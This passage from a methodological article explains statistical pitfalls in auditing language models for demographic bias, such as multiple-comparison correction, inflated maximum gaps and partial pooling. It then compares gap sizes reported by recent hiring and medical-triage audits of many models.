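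Bonferroni and Holm both limit the probability of making even one false finding. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant findings that are false. Bonferroni and Holm work however the tests are correlated. The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation, and tests on overlapping pairs of groups don't always meet that condition.

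### Which error to control, and over which tests

An auditor should limit the chance of any false finding when a single mistake would do real damage, such as when publicly accusing a named company. The false discovery rate is better for screening, where each finding gets a closer look and a false lead only means running some extra queries. If Benjamini–Hochberg leaves 400 significant gaps out of 5,376, about 20 or fewer should be false on average, though the auditor can't tell which ones from the method alone.

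Either way, the auditor has to decide which tests belong to the same family, which should contain every test that could have supported the same claim. For an employer that uses one model for one task, the family is 28 pairs, and Bonferroni requires a z of about 3.1. For a claim that one model discriminates in at least one of 12 tasks, the family is 336 tests and the required z is 3.8. For a claim that at least one of the 16 models does so, the family is 5,376 tests and the required z is 4.4.

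Correcting a group of tests together can change whether a result counts as significant. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) measured how often 24 models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others, and whether this depends on the countries involved. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 16 tests about the United States together, and three had a corrected p-value of 0.052. The correction formula implies that the original p-values were about 0.026 or lower, so each result would have been significant at the 0.05 level on its own.

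An auditor can also change the results by adding tests to a family. Adding irrelevant comparisons makes Bonferroni stricter, which helps a company that would prefer to find no gaps between groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold loosens when the auditor adds tests of obvious effects, such as whether work experience affects hiring decisions. Nearly all of those tests will be significant, which makes it easier for doubtful gaps between groups to count as significant too.

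### Correction does not measure size

Requiring a z of 4.4 raises the smallest significant gap by a factor of only 2.3. With a million answers per group and selection rates near 50%, that gap rises from 0.14 to 0.31 percentage points. Collecting five times as many answers would bring it back to 0.14.

Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't filter out gaps that are too small to matter. A finding counts as false only if the true gap is exactly zero, which is almost never the case for a language model. An auditor could report thousands of gaps of 0.3 points, almost all of them real, and none might be worth acting on.

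Correction for multiple comparisons matters much more once the auditor has counted the independent evidence properly. In the earlier example with 20 names per group and 500 résumés, the naive standard error was 0.1 points and the correct one was 0.4. With the naive figure, a one-point gap has a z of 10 and easily remains significant after correction for 5,376 tests. With the correct figure, its z is 2.5, which is significant for a single planned comparison but not after correction for thousands.

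The dispatch audit may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Guey and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and varied only the caller's opening and closing phrases, using each of ten pairs three times. If the three repeats nearly always agree, 30 answers contain about as much information as ten. The smallest difference a test could reliably detect would then be about 1.3 standard deviations, rather than the 0.74 Guey and colleagues calculated.

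### The largest gap is usually overstated

Suppose a model has a true gap of one percentage point in each of 100 occupations, and an auditor measures each gap with a standard error of one point. The largest measured gap will typically be about 3.5 points. An auditor who reports only that occupation will overstate its gap more than threefold and may invent an explanation for why it differs from the others.

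Correcting the p-value leaves this estimate unchanged, and the stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse among the results that pass. If the true gap is one point, the standard error is 0.5 and the threshold is a z-score of 4.4, only measured gaps above 2.2 points will count as significant. The gap will rarely be detected, and when it is, the estimate will be more than twice its true size.

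The best remedy is to measure the largest gap again with new names and new résumés. The selection does not inflate the second estimate, because the auditor chose the occupation before collecting the new data.

### The range between groups is always positive

Auditors often summarise many groups by subtracting the lowest selection rate from the highest. This range can't be negative, and random error makes it positive even when all the groups have the same true rate. The table shows its average size in that case. The second column is in units of the standard error of a single group's rate, and the other two assume a selection rate of 50%.

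| Groups | Average range (standard errors) | With 1,000 answers per group (points) | With 100,000 answers per group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 0.79 |

Two groups differ significantly at the 5% level when the gap between their rates is at least about 2.8 times the standard error of a single group's rate. If a model treats eight groups identically and the auditor picks out the highest and lowest rates after seeing the results, those two will differ significantly about half the time.

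The impact ratio has the same problem, especially when few applicants are selected. If eight groups all have a true selection rate of 5% and the auditor collects 1,000 answers for each, the impact ratio (the lowest measured rate divided by the highest) will typically be about 0.67. This is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the model treats all eight groups identically.

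In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six ways of summarizing the differences between groups, including the range, the ratio and the average distance from the mean. They divided about 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups, and all six summaries overstated the true differences. The error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model discriminates more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

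The variance between groups is the easiest of the six to correct, because on average:

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

If eight groups' rates have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and each rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, the estimated true variance is 1.8² − 1.6² = 0.68. The estimated true standard deviation is then about 0.8 points, less than half the observed 1.8.

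A bootstrap doesn't solve the problem by itself, because resampling the data adds a second layer of random error. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no true differences, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero. Subtracting the error once, as above, didn't help. When they subtracted both layers, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time. They then applied the method to a model that predicts income from census data. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences by race and age in how often the model recognised high earners, but the corrected ones included zero.

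Random error also inflates average absolute gaps. Guey and colleagues ranked their 11 models by this measure, from 0.269 levels of urgency for DeepSeek to 0.033 for Llama. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 levels and the 30 answers per version are independent, random error alone produces an average absolute gap of about 0.10. Several models in the middle of the ranking scored between 0.10 and 0.12. The error was probably smaller in practice, because many answers hardly varied, but it differs between models, so a model whose answers vary more could rank as more biased than a consistent one.

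### PowerBench's shuffling test

A more general remedy is to measure how large the range would be by chance and subtract it. PowerBench does this for eight languages, which its team treats as a sign of who the user is. Each of 576 requests about power exists in all eight, so the comparison is paired. For each model, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the refusal rate in each language and subtract the lowest from the highest.
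2. Within each request, randomly reassign the model's eight decisions to the eight languages.
3. Recalculate the range, and repeat the shuffle 5,000 times.
4. Subtract the average shuffled range from the real one. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a range at least as large as the real one.

The shuffle preserves how often the model refuses each request but removes any link between refusal and language. Shuffling has no effect on requests that the model refuses in all eight languages or in none, so differences between requests don't inflate the chance range.

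Ling-3.0-flash refused 6.1% of requests in French and 26.0% in Swahili. Its range across languages was 20.0 points, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. Gemma-4-31b had a range of 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. After correction, 20 of the 22 models in this analysis had a larger range than chance could explain. But the languages with higher refusal rates differed between models, so when Martorell and colleagues averaged over models, the range was at most 5 points for any type of request.

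They made a similar adjustment when comparing requests that shift power between the American and Chinese sides. For each model, they counted the requests whose outcome changed and measured how unevenly those changes split between the two directions. With only four changes, a three-to-one split is common by chance, so they subtracted the imbalance expected by chance. The remainder was clearly above zero for the two geopolitical sides and almost exactly zero for pairs of neutral countries, which served as a check on the method. Even so, average refusal rates differed between the geopolitical sides by at most 1.7 percentage points, so a bias that is well established after adjustment can still change few outcomes overall.

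If an audit reuses names, the shuffle should keep all the answers for a name together, as in a cluster bootstrap, and randomly reassign whole names to groups.

### Partial pooling

Shuffling shows whether gaps vary more than chance would allow, but not how large each one really is. Partial pooling estimates that by moving each measured gap towards the average of all the gaps, and moving the least precise ones furthest:

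pooled estimate = average gap + w × (measured gap − average gap)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps and s is the standard error of this gap. Suppose the average gap across occupations is one point, τ is one point, and the auditor measures a gap of six points for nurses. If the standard error is two points, w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is two points. If the standard error is 0.5 points, w is 0.8 and the estimate is five points. The method is called empirical Bayes when the auditor estimates the average and τ from the audit itself, for example with the variance correction described above.

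The best-known application to discrimination comes from the experiment with American employers mentioned earlier. Its researchers sent up to 1,000 applications to each of 108 large companies, about 84,000 in total. Applications with distinctively Black names received 7% fewer contacts than those with distinctively white names, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. But each company's estimated gap was imprecise, so a simple ranking would have put many companies in the wrong order.

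In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters instead gave 97 of these companies grades. For each pair of companies, their method either ranks one as more discriminatory or declares a tie. The penalty for a wrong ranking is four times the reward for a correct one, and a tie brings neither. A single pair considered alone is therefore worth ranking only if the probability of being right is above 80%.

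Grading companies on their own results alone produced three grades. Because discrimination varies considerably between industries, the team then also pooled companies within industries. This produced four grades, which explained 47% of the variation between companies, with an expected 5.2% of company pairs ranked in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps.

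An auditor could grade models or occupations in the same way, with developers or job families in place of industries. But pooling assumes that the gaps are similar enough for each to help estimate the others, so it can hide a real outlier that has little data. It also changes almost nothing when the standard errors are tiny, so it gives almost no protection if an auditor makes them too small by treating a million correlated answers as independent.

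### An automated search for biases

The methods so far assume that the auditor already knows which groups to compare. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose the comparisons. They looked for attributes that change a model's decision without appearing as a reason in its written reasoning, and tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

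For each task, the researchers sorted the applications into ten clusters and showed three from each to OpenAI's o3, which suggested attributes that might influence a decision. After removing duplicates and attributes that were hard to isolate, they had 90 for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions. Another model then edited each application into two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. The researchers dropped any attribute that a model cited in its reasoning more than 30% of the time.

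Testing began with about 200 applications per attribute and doubled the number at each stage. At every stage, the team used McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the decision changed:

z ≈ (changes in one direction − changes in the other) / √(all changes)

They applied a Bonferroni correction across the attributes tested for each model and task, which gave thresholds between 0.0003 and 0.0016. Checking the results at every stage also creates more chances of a false finding, so they made the early thresholds much stricter. If the final threshold is 0.001, a result must reach a z-score of about 6.6 after a quarter of the data, 4.7 after half and 3.3 at the end. They also stopped testing attributes that had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, these rules reduced computation by about a third.

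The search found 52 biases, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. In the six models for which the paper counts directions, every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Some of the 52 are the same phenomenon counted more than once, because the search sometimes tested several versions of the same attribute, including six versions of gender in hiring. The study applied the Bonferroni correction separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so about one false finding could be expected overall.

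Only 35 of the 52 biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed a much stricter test. The intervals probably don't account for the pairing, because they were calculated with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent samples. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. The reported interval is 2.7 to 9.3, but the p-value for the same result implies an interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6. The figure of 35 therefore understates the evidence that these differences are real.

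The sizes are less certain. The smallest gap that McNemar's test will detect 80% of the time is approximately:

minimum detectable gap = (z for the threshold + 0.84) × √(share of pairs that change / number of pairs)

If 20% of 1,600 pairs change, the smallest bias that can be detected reliably is 3.1 points at a significance threshold of 0.05 and 4.6 points at 0.001. Many of the 52 biases are smaller than that. Some could still be detected reliably because fewer pairs changed, but others probably passed because chance made them look larger. If 10% of 1,500 pairs change, a true bias of two points would pass a threshold of 0.001 only about 20% of the time, and whenever it passed, it would measure at least 2.7 points.

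The average effect of 3.4 points reported by Arcuschin and colleagues is more likely to be too high than too low for the biases they detected, because their strict rules remove small estimates and keep large ones. They call their effect sizes lower bounds because the rules suppress borderline results. The average does omit biases that the models mentioned openly. In one test, English proficiency changed a model's hiring decisions by 21.5 points, but the search excluded it because the model usually gave it as a reason.

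In a separate experiment, the team tested nine hiring attributes on Gemma 3 12B with three new sets of edits and no filters. The four attributes that the search had flagged as biases changed the selection rate by an average of 1.6 points, and the other five changed it by an average of 2.0. This shows that the significant attributes need not have the largest effects, although it isn't a direct replication because the original findings came mostly from other models. Suggesting that the applicant was Black raised the selection rate by about 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for a higher level of education.

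A related mistake is to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. In PowerBench, when a request would reduce someone's power with no gain for the user, models refused significantly more often if the target was larger. For requests in which the user gained power without taking it from anyone, the increase was not significant. Martorell and colleagues compared the two trends directly and found almost no difference (p = 0.83 after correction).

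### Analyses that nobody counts

A correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including unreported ones. Suppose an auditor tries three measures, four wordings and two ways of handling unreadable replies, for a total of 24 analyses. If these were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level by chance 71% of the time. Publishing only that one, with an uncorrected p-value, would be misleading. A company could also mislead readers by publishing only the analysis that shows the smallest gap.

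Preregistration limits both kinds of selection. Before collecting any answers, the auditor publishes a dated plan that lists the names, documents, wordings, models and main measure. The plan should also define the family of tests, the correction for multiple comparisons and the smallest gap that would lead to action. Readers can then check the report against the plan to see what is missing.

Auditors can also explore freely in one part of the data and test what they find in another. Similarly, the automated search gave the model that proposed the attributes only 30 applications per task and none of the decisions, so the model couldn't pick attributes that already appeared to have an effect. In an audit based on names, the second part should use new names as well as new résumés, or a quirk of the original names could produce the same false finding twice.

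## How large are the gaps that the biggest audits report?

The biggest hiring audits mostly report gaps of three percentage points or less by race and six or less by gender. When recent models select applicants at different rates, they usually favour Black applicants and women. Some medical audits report gaps of 10 points or more, but they use far fewer cases and their results conflict on the direction of the gap.

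### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of a field experiment on American employers, replacing the employers with language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one drawn from a list of distinctively white names and the other from a list of distinctively Black ones. Each model, run at temperature 0, received one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a callback, meaning a phone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men with women.

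The flip rates in this table are calculated from the paper's published counts of changed decisions. Both the callback rates and the flip rates are for the race comparison.

| Model | Callback rate | White minus Black (points) | Flip rate | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
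| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
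| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues applied McNemar's test, described in the previous section, to the pairs in which the decision changed. If names had no systematic effect, the decision in each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs and favoured the white applicant in 953 of them, compared with an expected 698 and a standard deviation of about 19.

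The test depends on how the flips split as well as how many there are. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, but these split almost evenly, 1,421 to 1,382, so its gap is not significant. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer in only 547 pairs, but these split 354 to 193, and its gap of 0.67 points is highly significant.

Four pairs shared each advert, so the team also ran a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole adverts. This made almost no difference. The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo is 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as 24,024 independent pairs would give. After a Bonferroni correction for 14 models, eight race gaps remain significant, but those for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast do not.

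The team did not cluster on names, though, and names were scarcer. If the lists held about 40 first names per race, with the one-point spread between names assumed in earlier sections, the names would add a standard error of 0.22 points. The five race gaps above one point would remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, but the three between 0.6 and 0.7 points would not.

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models. The claim about newer models has broad support. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favour Black names before correction and none significantly favour white names. The evidence about older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment efforts caused the change, but they ran no training experiment that could test this.

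The largest gap in the table is between women and men. Claude 3 Haiku called back about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The audit's impact ratios for race are all 0.93 or higher.

In the paper, GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although the adverts and the prompt were the same. This 32-point difference is more than five times the largest gap between groups, and the paper doesn't explain it. Something in the profiles or the processing evidently changed, which makes that model's results hard to trust.

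### Are the models more biased than employers?

Gao and colleagues compare their results with two field experiments. In the first, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

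The second is the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters with 108 large companies, which the previous section described. Gao and colleagues give its gap as 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 2.1. Applicants with Black names received 7% fewer contacts in that experiment, so the companies must have contacted between 23% and 30% of applicants with white names.

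| Who decided | White names | Black names | Gap (points) | Impact ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 108 large companies | 23% to 30% | 21% to 28% | 1.6 to 2.1 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 90% | 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points of the second experiment. That is true in points (though only just, if the right figure is 2.1), but the impact ratio reverses the order, because a model that calls back nine applicants in ten can hardly produce a low ratio of callbacks. Comparing rejections makes the model look much worse, since it rejected about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The odds ratio treats callbacks and rejections alike, and it puts the model between the two groups of employers. I think it is the fairest summary, but not one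 to rely on heavily, because an employer who contacts a quarter of applicants is doing a different job from a model that accepts almost everyone.

### Measures that are not gaps

In an early large audit, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) made about three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions using three embedding models. These models turn texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, the models favoured names associated with women in 11.1% of cases.

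This is a share of tests, and it doesn't show how much better or worse women did in any of them. Suppose a model selects 50% of women and 50.5% of men in every occupation. With 1,000 answers per group, a test will find a significant advantage for men about 4% of the time. That rises to 11% with 10,000 answers, 61% with 100,000 and nearly 100% with a million. An auditor could therefore report that men won 4% of the tests or nearly all of them, depending on the number of answers, when the gap is half a percentage point in every case. The remaining tests may be ties, so a low share for women doesn't mean that men won the rest.

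A score built from p-values has the same defect, because it tends to rise with sample size even when the gap stays the same. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, define bias as the average of 1 − p over comparisons between genders, reasoning that an unbiased model would give a p-value of 1. But when there is no difference, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an unbiased model scores about 0.5 on average. A model with a two-percentage-point gap around a selection rate of 50% would score about 0.63 in a typical audit with 1,000 answers per group, and 0.995 with 10,000. The paper uses this score to judge whether changes to the prompt reduced bias, a comparison that is fair only if the sample sizes match.

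Their ordinary results are more useful. They sent about 180,000 queries to most of seven older models, using 120 résumés, and found women 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. That percentage is relative, so it could mean that 10% of men and 11.4% of women were hired, or 80% of men and 91.6% of women.

### Women get more callbacks and lower salaries

In the same audit, most of the models offered less money to women than to men. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but the gap was under three cents across all industries combined. The 11-cent gap is the most extreme result from many combinations of model, prompt and industry, so chance probably contributed to it.

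Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in a much bigger audit. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They gave every version to five models, prompted once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert, with five requests each time. The design called for 1,490,400 requests in total. Each group had at least 670 distinct full names, so the number of names is not a limiting factor here.

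All five models estimated higher salaries for men in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of $80,000, that is about $780 to $2,260 a year. The estimates were also higher for men within every racial group and in all 48 variations of the analysis.

However, the versions differed in more than the name. A man's résumé might call him "decisive" and a woman's might call her "empathetic", so part of the gap reflects those words. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. If that share held for all the models, gender alone would change the estimate by about 0.3% to 1.7%.

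GPT-4o-mini appears in both of the large hiring audits. It called women back more often than men by 1.85 percentage points, but its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for men. An employer who audited only one of these tasks would miss the opposite gap in the other, and could easily widen it by correcting the model.

Other hiring audits, several of which Keita and colleagues review, are similarly mixed:

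- Gaebler and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Prasanna Tambe, found moderate disparities by race and gender among applicants for teaching jobs, slightly in favour of women and minorities.
- An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher, but Black men scored lower.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to the hiring prompt and found gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent them.

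The last result is four times the largest race gap in the 14-model audit. Gao and colleagues used one short prompt, which may not resemble the prompts employers use.

### The sixfold figure in emergency medicine

Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Their institution's account, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), reports that the study produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health. Each case appeared in 32 versions, 31 with a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high income" and one with no label. The 1.7 million recommendations work out to about six for each combination of case, version and model, but there are still only 1,000 independent cases.

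The models more often recommended advanced scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

The most striking number is that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for mental health assessment six to seven times as often, but secondary accounts disagree about what that rate is compared with. TechTarget, which interviewed one of the study's senior authors, compares it with what was "clinically indicated", while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, compares it with the rate for "other groups".

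Comparing a model's referral rate with doctors' could give a very different finding from comparing its rates across groups of patients. Suppose doctors would refer 5% of the patients, while a model refers 33% of gay patients and 30% of patients with no label. The model then refers gay patients 6.6 times as often as doctors would, but only 1.1 times as often as patients with no label, a gap of three percentage points. The problem would mainly be that the model refers too many patients in both groups.

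If the comparison is with other groups, the gap must be larger, but its size still depends on the base rate. A sixfold ratio means a gap of 10 percentage points if the base rate is 2%, and 50 points if it is 10%. The base rate cannot be above about 17%, because six times that would exceed 100%. A multiple reported without its base rate should not guide decisions about a medical system.

### Two follow-up audits with opposite results

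Members of the same team later ran similar audits in narrower areas of medicine. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, put 100 cases to 10 models and collected 136,000 answers. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing as for patients with no label, and 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women.

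An odds ratio of 1.63 would raise a referral rate of 10% to about 15%, or a rate of 50% to about 62%. Depending on the starting rate, the gap is therefore anywhere from small to about 12 points, and the higher rate is far less than six times the lower one.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 cases. It tested 12 models on 34 versions of each case, with five questions and 10 repeats, giving 2,040,000 answers. This time the models were less likely to refer the same kinds of patient. In diagnostically ambiguous cases, the gap was 12.2 points for Black transgender women and 9.1 for Black patients without housing.

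The audits also have opposite results for scans. Low-income patients with dizziness received recommendations for brain imaging 4.0 percentage points more often than unlabelled patients, but in the emergency study, low-income patients were more likely to get no further tests.

Random error probably doesn't explain the conflict over referrals. The interval for the 12.2-point gap runs from 10.3 to 14.0, which may be too narrow. If the gap varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of 100 cases alone would add a standard error of two points, but the gap would still be well above zero. More likely, the results conflict because the effect of a label depends on the illness, the models and how much clinical detail the case contains. Tessler and colleagues found that the gaps shrank when the cases included clearer diagnostic information.

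The choice of reference group may also matter. All of these audits compare labelled patients with a patient who has no label. The measured gap therefore combines the effect of being described as, say, transgender with the effect of having any social description in a medical note. Comparing two labelled patients would separate these effects.

### Triage decisions that flip by themselves

The triage audit by Young and Matthews collected 374,275 answers from five models. Flip rates with the standard prompt ran from 9.9% to 43.8%, but the share of patients placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points between men and women.

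DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest directional result. Its rating flipped between the woman and the man in 12.0% of pairs, and the woman received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. That works out to 8.2% of pairs against 3.8%, a net gap of 4.4 points. In chest pain cases, the woman received the less urgent rating in 91 flips and the man in 10. If the eight types of complaint had equal numbers of pairs, the net gap for chest pain was about seven points.

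Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. When they sent 499 cases to Gemini-3-Flash twice, only two ratings changed, which seems to justify the threshold. Their data also contain a better measure of noise for the other models, because one prompt removed the patient's name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. If this worked as described, the two requests in each pair became identical, so any remaining flips were noise.

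| Model | Flip rate, standard prompt | Flip rate, identity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For the last three models, removing all signs of the patient's identity did not reduce the flips. Young and Matthews treat the removal as a remedy that worked for some models and failed for others. I read the result mostly as a sign that these models change their ratings at random, though the comparison is imperfect because removing the patient's age also makes the task harder.

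DeepSeek's bias against women remains under this reading. Its flips split evenly when identity was removed and split 2.15 to 1 when it was present. Changing only the name, to another of the same race and gender, flipped 9.9% of its decisions, with an even split. Changing only the stated gender flipped 11.0%, with the woman worse off 1.57 times as often as the man. These conditions differ much more in the direction of the flips than in their total number.

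The prompt also affected the results. When Young and Matthews asked DeepSeek to reason step by step, its flip rate rose to 57.5%, and the difference between men and women in the two most urgent levels rose from 2.4 to 7.5 points.

### Large gaps that do not count as findings

The same two researchers published an audit of pain treatment in November 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* It tested 17 models in 24 configurations and collected 58,080 answers. Each patient had one of eight identities, stated outright or suggested by a name, and the baseline was always a white man.

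None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the false discovery rate across the study. The largest difference in rated pain in the main set of 50 cases was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than changing the seed did, by a median of half a percentage point.

Some differences in treatment were larger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men, with an interval from 4.0 to 17.7. The result remained significant after correction for that model's seven comparisons, but not after correction across the whole study. The same was true of five other comparisons, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. American doctors, by contrast, have tended to undertreat Black patients'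 pain.

In the hiring audit, by contrast, Gemma-4-31B had a gap of only 0.67 points, which easily passed the correction. That audit had 6,006 adverts, while the pain audit had 50 main cases. A reader who went by significance alone would worry about the hiring gap and overlook the much larger gap of 10.3 points in the pain audit.

One experiment in the pain audit also shows how a single name can create an apparent group effect. It used two white men's names as references. Gemma3 rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the model would have seemed to underrate white men's pain relative to other patients'.

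Answers varied far more between models than between patients. The white male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers from one model and 93% from another.

### The gaps side by side

The table shows the largest or most prominent gap from each audit, so most of these figures probably overstate the true gap. "Cases" is the number of adverts, résumés or patients in each audit.

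| Audit and outcome | Answers | Cases | Base rate | Gap | Ratio | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: callbacks by race, Llama-3.1-8B | 48,048 | 6,006 | 42% | 3.0 points | 0.93 | Black names favoured |
| Same audit: callbacks by gender, Claude 3 Haiku | 96,096 | 6,006 | 25% | 5.8 points | 0.79 | women favoured |
| Gerszberg and colleagues: hiring | about 180,000 per model | 120 | not stated | not stated | 0.87 | women favoured |
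| Keita and colleagues: salary | 1,490,400 | 2,484 | not applicable | 1.0% to 2.8% of salary | 0.97 to 0.99 | men favoured |
| Omar and colleagues: mental health assessment | 1.7 million | 1,000 | not stated | not stated | 6 to 7, reference disputed | more for LGBTQIA+ patients |
| Levartovsky and colleagues: mental health referral | 136,000 | 100 | not stated | odds ratio 1.63 | not stated | more for Black patients without housing |
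| Tessler and colleagues: mental health referral | 2,040,000 | 100 | not stated | 12.2 points | not stated | fewer for Black transgender women |
| Young and Matthews: urgency, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 374,275 | 9,346 | not stated | 4.4 points, net | not stated | women rated less urgent |
| Pain audit: opioid offers, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58,080 | 50 | not stated | 10.3 points | not stated | more for Black men |

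Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women is the best-documented large gap. It is large both in percentage points and as a ratio, and the flips favored women by more than three to one, although the gap is below Cohen's cut-off for a "small" effect. The 12.2-point gap in referrals for dizziness is bigger but is based on 100 cases. DeepSeek gave lower urgency ratings to women with chest pain, and the imbalance is large enough to take seriously whatever the base rate.

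Most race gaps in the 14-model audit are small and, for the names and adverts it used, fairly certain. The salary gap is also small and fairly certain, although losing a few per cent of pay every year is a more tangible loss than it looks when expressed as a ratio of 0.97.

Other careful audits, including the pain audit and *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no statistically significant gaps after correction. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested 36 planned contrasts.

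Audits sometimes find gaps in opposite directions, which makes it harder to generalize about bias than the size of the gaps does. Black transgender women got more mental health referrals in one audit and fewer in another. Averaging the two would produce a small gap that describes neither result. A hospital would learn more from testing its own model on the kinds of patients it treats.

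## How can an audit show that a gap is too small to matter?

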